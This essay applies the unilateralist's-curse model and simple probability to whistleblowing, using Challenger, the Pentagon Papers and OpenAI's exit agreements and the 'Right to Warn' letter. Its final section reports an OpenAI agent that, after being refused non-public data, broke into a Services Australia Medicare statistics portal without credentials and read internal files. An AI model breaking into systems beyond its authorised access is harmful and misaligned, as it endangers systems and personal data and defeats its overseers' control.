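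Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the boosters, at first supported his engineers. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior executive there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided without polling the engineers, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol recommended launching.

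The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "in order to accommodate a major customer." Thiokol had a financial motive to do so, since its original contract with NASA was worth an estimated $800 million and part of its payment depended on NASA's assessment of its work. In July 1985 Boisjoly had warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not fix the seals. NASA also had a schedule to keep, and had already called off one launch that day because of high winds.

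But a motive doesn't prove that money changed the managers' minds. Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him. He pointed to tests in which an O-ring still sealed after staff had cut an eighth of an inch out of it. Lund said he was used to proving to NASA that a motor was ready, and that evening found himself trying to prove that it was not, which he couldn't do. Thiokol also stood to lose a great deal if a shuttle crashed. Still, the managers could be sure that a delay would annoy NASA, while a crash was only a possibility.

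### What nobody disclosed before the launch

The original warning to NASA was not whistleblowing, because Thiokol itself presented it. Thiokol did not tell NASA that its engineers still opposed the launch after their managers had changed position. After Kilminster read out the new recommendation, Marshall's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy took this to mean there was no dissent. But Boisjoly, who had argued against the launch less than an hour earlier, stayed silent because he had already made his case and believed that managers were entitled to decide.

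Any of the 34 people the Commission lists as participants could still have called a more senior official in the next 12 hours or so. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, was one of two officials everyone involved was supposed to contact with weather-related objections. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, kept telling Mulloy and Reinartz that the launch should be delayed, but they told him it was not his concern. Later that night the two spoke to Aldrich about ships and ice but did not mention the O-rings. Reinartz admitted to the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter higher.

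Aldrich, two other senior officials and the launch director testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had. He had a clear motive to say so after the disaster, but Thiokol had proposed a simple limit, and he would have had to overrule a contractor to ignore it.

The fuller account came out in February, beginning with testimony from Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald at Kennedy on the 14th. On the 25th, Boisjoly described the private discussion and Lund explained why he had changed his mind. Mulloy and Hardy defended their reading of the data the next day. In May, Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, testified that he had believed for months that the company should ship no more motors until it fixed the seals. Asked whether he had told anyone, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." By then there was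 little doubt that the engineers had been worried about the part that failed, which the Rogers Commission found to be the seals in a joint of the right booster.

### How much an employer's refusal should count

A judgment is conflicted if the person making it gains or loses depending on the answer, whether or not the answer is true. Such a judgment can still be evidence, and the odds rule from the LaMDA case shows how much weight to give it. Suppose an employee is 75% confident that a disclosure would do good, and her employer refuses to allow it. If the employer refuses 95% of the time when disclosure would be good and always when it would be bad, the likelihood ratio of its refusal is 0.95. Her odds fall from 3:1 to 2.85:1, so she should still be 74% confident.

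An impartial reviewer's refusal would be much more worrying than the employer's, even if the wording were identical, because the reviewer would refuse good disclosures less often. If the reviewer refuses 20% of good disclosures and 80% of bad ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and the whistleblower's confidence that disclosure is right should fall to 43%.

An employee should treat a refusal as a sign that the company has something to hide only if the company refuses more often when disclosure would do good. That is possible, since an honest company might welcome an inspector whom a dishonest one would turn away. If her employer refused 95% of good disclosures but only 60% of bad ones, its refusal should raise her confidence that disclosure would do good from 75% to 83%. But she would need some evidence that her employer behaves like this. If she knows only that it has a conflict of interest,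 its refusal is almost no evidence either way.

A conflicted employer's agreement to a disclosure, however, is very strong evidence that the disclosure would not be harmful. On the first set of figures, the employer never agrees to a harmful disclosure, so its permission would be conclusive. Thiokol's first recommendation went against its interest in pleasing NASA, and its second did not. NASA therefore had more reason to believe the first, yet Mulloy later said that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved the issue.

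### Replies on the employer's behalf

An employer can have a stake in the answer and still know more than the employee. Suppose the employer's private judgment is usually right, but self-interest sometimes makes it refuse to disclose even when it judges that it should. If an employee starts out 75% confident that disclosure is right, and her evidence is independent of her employer's, the table shows how confident she should be after a refusal.

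| How often self-interest overrides a judgment in favour of disclosure | Employer's judgment is 75% accurate | Employer's judgment is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 14% |
| Half the time | 68% | 62% |
| 90% of the time | 74% | 73% |

The employer's superior knowledge matters a lot if the employer is impartial, but hardly at all if it would nearly always refuse. The employee can often learn more by asking for the employer's reasons, because she can check them whatever the motive behind them. Mason's tests showed that a damaged ring could seal, but Mulloy testified that they were done at ambient temperature, so they did not address the worry that a cold ring would move too slowly. Mulloy also cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F. These were more relevant, although they used a test device rather than a real joint.

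The whistleblower may have a conflict of interest too, which weakens her judgment as evidence just as her employer's conflict weakens its refusal. McDonald told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he wouldn't want to be the one explaining the launch to a board of inquiry. The feeling is honourable, but someone who expects more blame for a disaster than for a delay has a reason to prefer delay whether or not the danger is real. An employee with a grudge, or one whose memos have been ignored for a year, has a similar problem. Suppose she would conclude that disclosure was right 90% of the time when it was, and 60% of the time when it wasn't. If she thought disclosure was as likely to be right as wrong before looking at the evidence, reaching that conclusion should make her only 60% confident.

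Every company has some interest in its secrets, so a person determined to disclose could dismiss any refusal as a conflict of interest, much as Lemoine dismissed his manager's disbelief as faith. A would-be whistleblower should look at what the company has done when the truth was unwelcome. Thiokol's record was mixed. In August 1985 it joined Marshall in briefing NASA headquarters on every known case of damage to the seals, although the briefing concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly. Thiokol also set up a team to solve the problem, but in October Ebeling began a report on the team's progress with the word "HELP!" and complained that others were delaying its work by every possible means. An engineer who knew all this could reasonably think that Thiokol would sometimes listen, and give its refusal a little more weight than the 95% figure implies.

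### Why a staff vote may not help

If the employer has a conflict of interest, asking the staff to vote may not give a better answer, because a majority vote cancels out only independent errors, not a bias that everyone shares.

Suppose a disclosure would do good (V\* = +1), but everyone at a company undervalues it by 1.5 because it would hurt them all, as it might if they all owned shares. Each person also makes an independent error of the usual size. One person deciding alone will reject the disclosure 69% of the time, a majority of five 83% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99.99% of the time. A single employee may make an error large enough to offset the bias, but a vote averages out individual errors and not the bias they all share.

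Bostrom and colleagues accept this limit on their proposal. They expect majority voting to reduce a group's bias only if its members' biases are at least partly independent. They also warn about their norm of deferring to existing institutions, because deferring does not correct any bias in the institution's own judgment. An employee who leaves the decision to her company avoids acting just because she is the most excitable of a hundred people, but her company may be almost sure to say no.

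But staff who share an employer do not always share its bias. Thiokol's engineers depended on the same contract as their managers, and none of them argued for the launch that evening, though Boisjoly acknowledged that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision. A poll that evening might still have gone against launching. That result would have been much more valuable as evidence than a poll in favour, because the voters would have been going against their own commercial interest.

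### When one "no" should be enough

NASA's launch procedure gave each contractor considerable power to block a launch. Each had to certify in writing that its equipment was ready, and Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Under the principle of conformity, each party in a blocking case like this should normally be slower to object. But it can be right to follow the most pessimistic judgment when one error is much worse than the other, and here a needless delay wastes days and money, while a mistaken launch can kill the crew.

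Suppose five independent reviewers are each right 75% of the time about whether a launch is safe, like the five colleagues in the LaMDA case. If any one of them can stop a launch, they will hold up 76% of safe launches and allow 0.1% of dangerous ones. With a majority vote, they will hold up 10% of safe launches and allow 10% of dangerous ones. If one proposed launch in 20 is dangerous, giving everyone a veto is the better rule as long as losing a shuttle is more than about 120 times as bad as a needless delay. Most people would probably say that it is. But the veto would delay so many safe launches that Mulloy's complaint about waiting until April is easier to understand. Letting the most pessimistic reviewer decide is practical only if the reviewers are accurate or it is easy to try again.

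The people with the evidence must also hold the veto. Thiokol had a veto, but its engineers did not, so four managers could change the engineers' "no" to a "yes" before it reached NASA. The objection must be clear, too. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that flying with ice on the launch pad was safe. Rockwell's managers thought they had withheld approval, but Aldrich did not hear an instruction to stop. The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and determined that the ice did not cause the accident.

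In both disputes NASA seemed to expect the contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. Boisjoly could not have proved that the seals would fail, since they had survived every earlier flight. Under a rule meant to favour caution, he should only have needed to show that nobody had good evidence the seals would hold at that temperature.

The same reasoning supports a low threshold for some disclosures. A call to Aldrich that evening would have reached someone who could delay the launch and question Thiokol's engineers. If the caller was wrong, the probable harm was a short delay, so the engineers didn't need to be nearly certain of disaster to justify calling.

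### A duty that does not depend on the benefit

In all these calculations, the case for disclosure rests on its expected benefit. The philosopher Michael Davis disagrees, and he tested his alternative on Boisjoly's testimony to the Commission. He objects to the standard account of whistleblowing, which includes De George's conditions, because it treats disclosure as a way to prevent harm. Boisjoly could not save the crew by testifying, and whistleblowers often fail to prevent what they report. They also tend to suffer greatly for it, which is a lot to demand of people merely because they are in a position to help.

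In Davis's complicity theory, the duty to disclose comes from the employee's own part in the wrong. It applies to someone who voluntarily joined a legitimate organisation and learned what she knows through her work there. She must believe that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. Boisjoly's testimony fits the theory because his silence would have helped put a false version of events on the record. Davis thinks that if a false record counts as a "harm", the word means little more than "wrong".

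Critics reply that Davis has misread both the standard account and cases such as Challenger. The testimony could well have prevented harm, because NASA intended to fly the shuttle again. It is also unclear whether the testimony was whistleblowing, because Thiokol may have consented to it. The company later told Congress that it was proud of the employees who had testified.

The theory does account for the responsibility that comes from being involved in the work, which an estimate of benefit leaves out. The Online Ethics Center notes that Ebeling said on television ten years after the accident that he should have done more. He had worked on the motors and had come to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping them. Someone who had found the test results in a bin might have had as good a chance of preventing the launch, but it would be odd for him to feel responsible in the same way.

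If Davis is right, whether an employee must disclose depends little on how many others could. Her part in the wrong remains hers even if fifty colleagues could also report it. But the curse can still affect her belief that there is a wrong. Among many honest employees, the one who most overestimates the company's guilt will be the first to feel complicit. Under Davis's theory, she has no duty to disclose if her belief is false, but she can judge whether it is true only from her evidence. What well-informed colleagues think should therefore still affect her confidence. The theory also seems able to require a disclosure that does more harm than good, because her duty does not depend on weighing the two.

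The theory may in one respect demand less than an estimate of benefit would. On the night before the launch, Boisjoly thought his managers were making a bad decision, but one that was theirs to make. If he saw it as an honest mistake rather than serious wrongdoing, complicity gave him no duty to go over their heads. The possible benefit of calling Aldrich was still a good reason to do it.

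## The Pentagon Papers, 1971: whose judgment should count

On 13 June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing parts of a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on it, had leaked it hoping to shorten the war. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, who might have won a vote among the people who understood the seals, Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among the people who could have leaked the history. Bostrom and his co-authors did not want to conclude that he should therefore have kept quiet, so they asked whether other people should have had a vote.

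### Who had the study

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, ordered the study in late 1966. Some 36 analysts worked on it, according to Prados (2011), in *National Archives NARA Releases Pentagon Papers 40 Years Later*, and it filled 47 volumes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* reports that only 15 copies existed, though the National Archives says there were at least 15. Two copies were at RAND, the research centre where Ellsberg worked, and nobody could read them unless two of the three former officials who had deposited them agreed. Morton Halperin, one of the three, said in testimony reproduced in Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo* that the material was to stay in a separate safe, outside RAND's normal system for top secret papers.

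Nobody seems to have counted how many people had read much of the study. The analysts wrote their papers individually, and Famous Trials describes a professional staff that rotated frequently, so most of them probably knew their own part best. Clark Clifford, who was secretary of defense when the study was finished, said he never read it. Probably far fewer than 36 people had read widely in the study and could also get a copy.

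Ellsberg began photocopying a RAND set in October 1969, with help from a former colleague, Anthony Russo. He first hoped Congress would make the study public. He gave parts of it to J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and later approached Senator George McGovern. Both opposed the war, but neither released the study. In March 1971 Ellsberg gave Neil Sheehan, a *Times* reporter, access to the papers, and Sheehan copied them.

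The senators' refusals should have worried Ellsberg more than the silence of officials who supported the war, because one would expect opponents of the war to welcome the material. But the senators also had interests of their own, since McGovern was running for president and Fulbright's committee depended on the government for other secrets.

Ellsberg held back four volumes about attempts to negotiate peace because he did not want to disrupt any talks. He was therefore willing to judge V\* separately for different parts of the study. This is evidence that he was careful, but he could still have been wrong about the other 43 volumes.

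The Nixon administration went to court to stop the newspapers, and on 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that they could publish. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg and Russo, but in 1973 the judge dismissed the case because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The first ruling was about whether the government could block publication in advance and the second was about how the government had behaved, so neither settled whether the leak was a good idea.

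### The vote he would have lost

Bostrom and colleagues reason that most of Ellsberg's peers with the necessary clearance presumably did not think a leak would serve the common good, so he would have stayed silent if he had followed an imagined vote among them.

Nobody held such a poll, so the result is a guess, though a plausible one. The relevant people to poll are those who were in a position to leak. Thousands of people had top secret clearance, but clearance alone did not give them access to the study in the safe at RAND. Probably only a few dozen people could have leaked it, and some of them had helped to make the policies it described and so had a stake in the answer.

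This case is a bigger problem for the imagined vote than for other forms of conformity. The best shared threshold for a group of about 30 was 2, or twice the size of a typical error. Someone who believed that publication could shorten a war and was prepared to go to prison for it may well have had an estimate above 2. But a vote doesn't account for the size of each person's estimate, so one person with an estimate of 5 is outvoted by two people with estimates of −0.1.

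In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues discuss Ellsberg alongside a cartel of mafia bosses, under the heading "Empowering powerful groups". Any boss can break the cartel by leaving it, so a rule that makes the bosses defer to each other may help them and hurt everyone else. Ellsberg's case raises a similar worry, because the people who might have valued the leak most, such as the American public and opponents of the war abroad, were not able to make it. In the 2016 paper, Bostrom and colleagues leave out the mafia bosses and use Ellsberg to illustrate the objection that history seems to favour people who defy their peers.

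Both versions suggest the same solution, letting more people vote. The draft suggests including everyone the action would affect. The 2016 paper also suggests including everyone competent to judge the action, whether or not they could take it. The two rules can produce very different electorates. A retired diplomat might qualify as competent, while a conscript waiting to be sent to Vietnam would qualify as affected.

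A larger electorate will not always favour disclosure. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives an example in which two of the three people able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions affected are against it. Similarly, customers could vote against an employee publishing her company's customer records even if most of her colleagues voted for it.

A whistleblower who bases her decision on an imagined vote can choose an electorate that agrees with her. Ellsberg could have imagined a vote of American citizens, of soldiers, or of everyone in North and South Vietnam. Suppose a leak would do harm, and each of these three electorates has a 16% chance of wrongly approving it. If their errors are independent and the whistleblower needs only one to approve, her chance of getting approval is about 40%, the same as the chance of a leak if three people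 with that error rate could each leak alone. She should therefore choose the electorate before she guesses how it would vote.

### Asking people who do not know the secret

Outsiders may be unable to judge whether a secret should be revealed because they do not know it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this difficulty in a note to the 2013 draft, using the example of scientists who know how to make HIV airborne. The public cannot evaluate the danger of publishing the method without learning something about it, and telling everyone the method would publish it before they had decided whether to.

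Manosevitz makes a similar point about intelligence in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of a book by the political theorist Rahul Sagar. People without inside knowledge can hardly tell whether a leak has exposed wrongdoing or damaged a legitimate programme. The review appeared on the website of the CIA, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the point seems right.

The draft's remedy is a hypothetical vote. The scientists imagine that other people know the secret, then ask whether a majority of them would want it released in the actual world, where few people know it. The vote must be about the actual world because publication would seem harmless in the imagined one, where there would be nobody left to tell. The 2016 paper also proposes a wider electorate, but that passage doesn't state this condition.

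This would have helped Ellsberg somewhat, by directing his attention to people other than his colleagues and stopping him from treating their ignorance as opposition. But he would have had to imagine the citizens' judgments himself. If he overestimated what the documents proved, the imagined citizens would have done the same, and they could not have pointed out a danger to negotiations that he had overlooked.

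The effect of this depends on how much of a whistleblower's own error carries over into her estimate of what an informed majority would think. In the earlier example, five people could each make a harmful disclosure (V\* = −1). Suppose each of them discloses if she thinks an informed majority would approve, and her estimate of the majority's opinion is correct except for some share of her own error. The results are as follows.

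| Share of her own error that she passes on | Chance that a harmful disclosure happens |
|---|---|
| All of it | 58% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 50% | 11% |
| None | 0% |

If she passes on all of her error to the imagined voters, the vote achieves nothing, whether she imagines ten voters or 200 million. A real vote works because different people make different mistakes, but her imagined voters all make hers. The exercise could still be worthwhile, since leaving out half of her error lowers the danger by about four-fifths.

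She is more likely to manage that if she gives the imagined voters the best case against disclosure as well as her own. For Ellsberg, this would have meant writing down how an experienced negotiator would defend keeping each volume secret. She can also use real evidence about what outsiders want. Without revealing anything in the study, a survey could ask whether the public should learn that officials had misled it about a war, even at some risk to diplomacy.

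Real public opinion can also contain fewer independent judgments than it seems. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on a subject from the same guru, so their agreement reflects only one person's judgment. By 1971, millions of Americans had formed their views of the war partly from official statements that the study contradicted.

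### When colleagues want different things

Widening the electorate makes more sense when people disagree about values. Like the two accountants who agreed on the facts of a fraud, two officials might agree that a leak would show the public how several administrations had misled it, and that it had a 30% chance of setting back peace talks. They might still disagree about whether the public's right to know is worth that risk, and reading all 47 volumes together might not settle the disagreement.

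Asking more officials would not settle it either. If people who choose careers in national security tend to value secrecy and loyalty more than other citizens do, a vote among them will reflect that preference more reliably as the group grows.

A whistleblower should therefore discount opposition that comes only from values, but she may not know why a colleague is opposed. Suppose that 80% of officials would oppose any leak on principle, while the other 20% judge by the consequences and have evidence that is 75% accurate. An official will then oppose a good leak 85% of the time and a bad one 95% of the time, so each official's opposition multiplies the odds that the leak is good by about 0.89. If the officials' errors are independent, a whistleblower who began 75% confident that the leak was good should still be 66% confident after four colleagues oppose it, but only 6% confident after 35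 do.

The second figure shows that officials' opinions still matter even if most of them object on principle, as long as enough of them know the facts. Ellsberg could reasonably have given their opinions less weight because few of the other 35 analysts had read most of the study. If he could have talked to the officials safely, he would have learned most by asking what might change their minds. Their answers would have shown whether they disagreed with him about facts, such as whether publication would endanger soldiers, or about values, such as whether anything could justify breaking an oath.

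Some of the disagreement in 1971 was factual. The government told the Supreme Court in a secret brief that publication would reveal 11 secrets. Prados reports that researchers later compared the list with the text of the study and the history of the war, and found the claims "exceedingly thin even in 1971". He published this through the National Security Archive, which campaigns for declassification, so he is not neutral either, but readers can check the documents. Ellsberg's own prediction was not especially accurate, since American troops were still fighting in Vietnam more than a year after the leak.

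Another commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse does not apply to Ellsberg, because most of the people who declined to leak the study had taken part in the actions it revealed and were not trying to serve the common good. The commenter also says that the argument depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths has no reason to treat other people's values as evidence about them.

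That seems an inadequate defence of the whistleblower. If there is a correct answer to how much secrecy should count, she may be wrong about it, and disagreement from thoughtful colleagues should make her less sure. If there is no correct answer, her colleagues have made no mistake by valuing secrecy more than she does, and she needs some other reason why her values should decide a matter that affects a whole country. Bostrom and colleagues do not try to settle this. They assume that the common good depends partly on everyone's wellbeing, but leave open how wellbeing should count and whether other things matter too.

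### Who may override official secrecy

The political philosopher Rahul Sagar asks who is entitled to make this decision in his 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*. According to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013), he argues that officials benefit from cover-ups, while judges and lawmakers defer too much to the executive, so leaks may be the most credible check on the abuse of secrecy. But leakers and journalists have no mandate, and the Claremont Review of Books quotes Sagar's objection that only people whom citizens have "directly or indirectly endorsed" should make such decisions.

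Sagar accepts leaks only under strict conditions, listed in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics*. A leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and pose no disproportionate threat to public safety. The leaker must use the least drastic means available and give his name so that the public can examine his motives.

In the model, these conditions raise the threshold. In American law, "clear and convincing" is a stricter standard than "more likely than not", so requiring it should stop some people whose evidence has misled them. Having to give their names puts whistleblowers at personal risk, which discourages people with weak cases but also some with strong ones. Ellsberg met that condition when he publicly acknowledged, before the Supreme Court ruled, that he was the source.

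Candice Delmas gives leakers somewhat more freedom. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), she calls the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets "political vigilantism", meaning that the leaker crosses the boundaries around those secrets to challenge how the state uses its power. She considers this wrong in a democracy unless something outweighs it, because citizens have decided together who holds which powers.

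Delmas rejects several other explanations of why leaking is wrong. A promise of secrecy does not bind someone to keep every secret, just as a gangster's promise to kill a rival does not bind him. Leaking need not be disloyal, since a person can break the law out of concern for her country. Henry Kissinger complained that the people who leaked the Pentagon Papers wanted to undermine confidence in the government. Delmas agrees that leaks reduce trust but argues that trust is valuable only if the government deserves it.

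On her account, three conditions can together justify a leak. The government must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should try lawful channels first, unless they would be useless, and must take care to limit the harm. Ellsberg's approaches to senators count in his favour on the second condition, and his decision to withhold the diplomatic volumes does so on the third.

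Delmas's first condition is broader than Sagar's because it covers policies that may be legal. That makes sense if the public has a right to debate mass surveillance or the conduct of a war, but it also gives the leaker more to decide. Well-meaning officials will disagree more often about what the public "ought to know", which depends on values, than about whether an official broke the law, which is largely a question of fact.

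Delmas considers the objection that a leaker who decides which secrets are legitimate has taken over a power that voters gave to the government. She replies that we already let people judge for themselves whether a law is too unjust to obey, and that past leakers have mostly revealed things that clearly should have been public. She cites a claim in a documentary that most National Security Agency employees who knew about the agency's domestic surveillance programme opposed it. If Edward Snowden's informed colleagues had voted on the programme, they might therefore have sided with him, though they would not necessarily have voted to leak the documents.

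Delmas also claims that the risk from deluded leakers is "next to null" if they satisfy her second and third conditions. This is too optimistic. Careful editing can protect an agent's name, and a superior may correct a misunderstanding, but neither will stop someone who is wrong about the overall effect of a leak and has heard nothing to change their mind. If 30 officials apply the three conditions separately, the one who most overestimates the public's need to know is still the most likely to decide that a secret meets them.

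A different argument for deference is that official procedures tend to produce better decisions than individuals do. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that soldiers should usually follow orders from a state that makes a genuine effort to ensure its wars are just, even when they privately disagree. A clerk who sees one file could, for the same reason, defer to a decision that lawyers, ministers and a committee have reviewed. But the argument holds only if the procedure worked. If the file shows that officials lied to the committee, the committee's approval is little evidence that the policy was sound.

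More secret oversight may not solve this. *The ethics of whistleblowing* (Bellaby, 2018) argues that extending secrecy to the overseers adds another layer of people whom nobody can observe. Cato Unbound's *The Role of Whistleblowers and the Importance of "Going Public"* (2019) presents whistleblowing as a solution to a principal-agent problem, in which officials act on behalf of voters who cannot easily watch them. A whistleblower has detailed knowledge of the officials' work that neither voters nor Congress can get.

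If officials are the public's agents, the public's values should determine V\*, which supports a wider electorate. Sagar could answer that the public has already chosen, by electing a government and letting it keep secrets. That answer is strong for secrets that voters would expect a government to keep, such as the location of troops. It is much weaker for evidence that the government misled voters, because they need that evidence to decide whether to re-elect it. Much of the Pentagon Papers was such evidence, and Ellsberg had a better claim to act for the public when he copied those volumes than he would have had by leaking the diplomatic ones.

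### The historical record

A more general objection to conformity is that historical evidence seems to support acting as Ellsberg did. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if everyone had followed their principle throughout history, the net effect might not have been positive, since dissidents and visionaries began much of what people now regard as progress. In the 2013 draft, they add that the principle seems to require Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. They call this implication "embarrassing for our argumentation".

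*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the concession much further. It lists other people who did good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom. It argues that punishment, tribal loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a principle of conformity would slow progress further. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, it says people should argue from the specific dangers.

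Most of these examples do not test the model because they do not meet all of its assumptions. Schindler's and Tubman's opponents did not share their aims, so the dispute was not over how best to achieve them. The essay also mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Assessing the warning was his job, so it is hard to say who the other members of his group would be. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, fits better. Other doctors also wanted to save patients and could look at the same death rates, and many of them were still wrong. But a hospital could try handwashing for a month and stop if it did not work.

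Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember successes better than failures. Suppose 100 people act alone, and 40 do good while 60 do harm. If historians remember half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, the record will contain 20 successes and six failures. More than three-quarters of the remembered cases will be successes, even though only 40% of all the cases were. As an example of a failure, Bostrom and his co-authors cite Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for sport, with disastrous results for the land.

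The record also omits good disclosures that nobody made, which biases it the other way. While McNamara's team was at work, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, ordered a similar review of how his department had handled intelligence on Vietnam. Prados says the review never leaked and is hardly known as a result. If publishing it in 1971 would have done good, no list of the harms of conformity includes that loss. Because the two omissions bias the record in opposite directions, a list of famous cases cannot show how often acting alone does harm.

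Leaks that do good may be rarer than leaks that do harm but have larger effects. If one leak does 100 units of good and nine others each do five units of harm, the ten together do 55 units of good. A rule that stopped all ten would be bad, but a rule that stopped only the nine harmful ones would be excellent. We can't use the record against conformity without knowing which leaks conformity would have prevented. A higher threshold mainly stops people who only slightly favour acting, which may not describe many famous dissidents, whereas an imagined vote among peers would have stopped most of them.

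In the 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues give two explanations of how acting alone could have turned out well even if the curse is real. The first is luck, since a gambler can win an irrational bet. They point out that even centuries of good outcomes could be luck if the outcomes were connected, because many separate decisions to defy authority may have amounted to one large bet that science would turn out well. The second explanation is that people were too deferential for other reasons, and the curse partly corrected this.

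The two explanations lead to opposite advice. If good luck explains the past, people should start conforming now. If the curse offsets excessive deference, removing only the curse could make things worse, which the authors compare to wearing one new boot and one old moccasin. They suspect that scientists have become much less deferential since Galileo's time, so the curse may now be a greater danger in science. But many whistleblowers still suffer retaliation, so the second explanation is more plausible for them, at least where few people can disclose.

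A good historical record could still give a whistleblower a starting point. If 60% of comparable leaks had done good, she should start with odds of 3 to 2 that hers would do good too, then adjust them for what she knows. The hard part is deciding which leaks are comparable. In 1971 Ellsberg would have needed a list of wartime leaks of official histories, including the forgotten ones.

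## OpenAI, 2024–2026: the model inside an AI laboratory

Ellsberg could ask himself what the public would want to know about a war it was already arguing over, but people who work at AI laboratories may hold secrets that outsiders do not suspect exist. Two recent cases at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, test the unilateralist's curse model. In 2024 a former employee revealed contract terms that hundreds of people had probably seen but nobody had made public. In 2026 the company waited about four weeks before telling Australia that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website, and no employee is known to have told anyone sooner.

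### The exit agreements

For years OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, people who refused to sign or broke the agreement risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed.

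Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 without signing the company's exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 to $2 million. On 17 May Vox published an investigation of the agreements, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not take back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

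More than 500 people may have signed before then, by one estimate on LessWrong. All of them had read the terms, so Kokotajlo did not have better evidence than they did. They probably did not stay silent because they thought disclosure would harm the public. If the disclosure was worth three times the size of a typical error in judging its value (V\* = +3), fewer than one person in 700 would have misjudged it as harmful. Almost all of the silence must have had another cause, and the terms they had signed supplied one.

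The person who spoke was therefore one of the few who had not signed, and not, as the unilateralist's curse would predict, the one with the highest estimate of V\*. He had refused because he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired that spring, says he also turned down equity rather than sign. At least two of the perhaps 500 people who knew the terms could thus have described them without breaking the agreement.

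A secrecy clause can even make silence evidence in favor of disclosure. A journalist might know that people leave OpenAI but never have seen the exit papers. If 5% of leavers would mention the terms in public when they were mild, and only 0.5% when they were harsh and secret, each silent leaver multiplies the odds that the terms are harsh by 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05. Fifty silent leavers multiply the odds by about ten, if they decide independently. Kokotajlo had read the terms, so he could learn nothing about them this way, but the same calculation shows why he had no reason to count the signers' silence as fifty or 500 votes against disclosure.

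### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

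Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that this would let safety staff disclose secrets "at will, based on their own judgement". The blogger thezvi quotes his reply alongside the letter in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam was describing the unilateralist's curse, though he did not mention it. If 20 people with the same information may each publish it, and publication would be harmful (V\* = −1), at least one of them will publish it 97% of the time. If they must leave the decision to one outside body that judges as accurately as any one of them, the figure falls to 16%.

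The signers' proposal gets much of this benefit, because they accepted that employees should use an adequate process first, once one exists. But they did not say whether a process that works properly but ends in a refusal has failed. If an employee may publish after any refusal, the outside body only delays the decision, and the most alarmed of the 20 will still make it. If she must accept a considered refusal, Achiam's objection is much weaker. The signers wanted employees to remain free to go to the public until their company has such a process, and the objection still applies during that time.

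Achiam also said that staff had always been free to voice worries about AI in public, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. This is hard to accept in the case of former staff, whose exit agreements barred them from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of public facts. But he was right that giving a warning is different from leaking a document. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed the letter while saying that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about.

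### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agent then got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. The agent read internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file.

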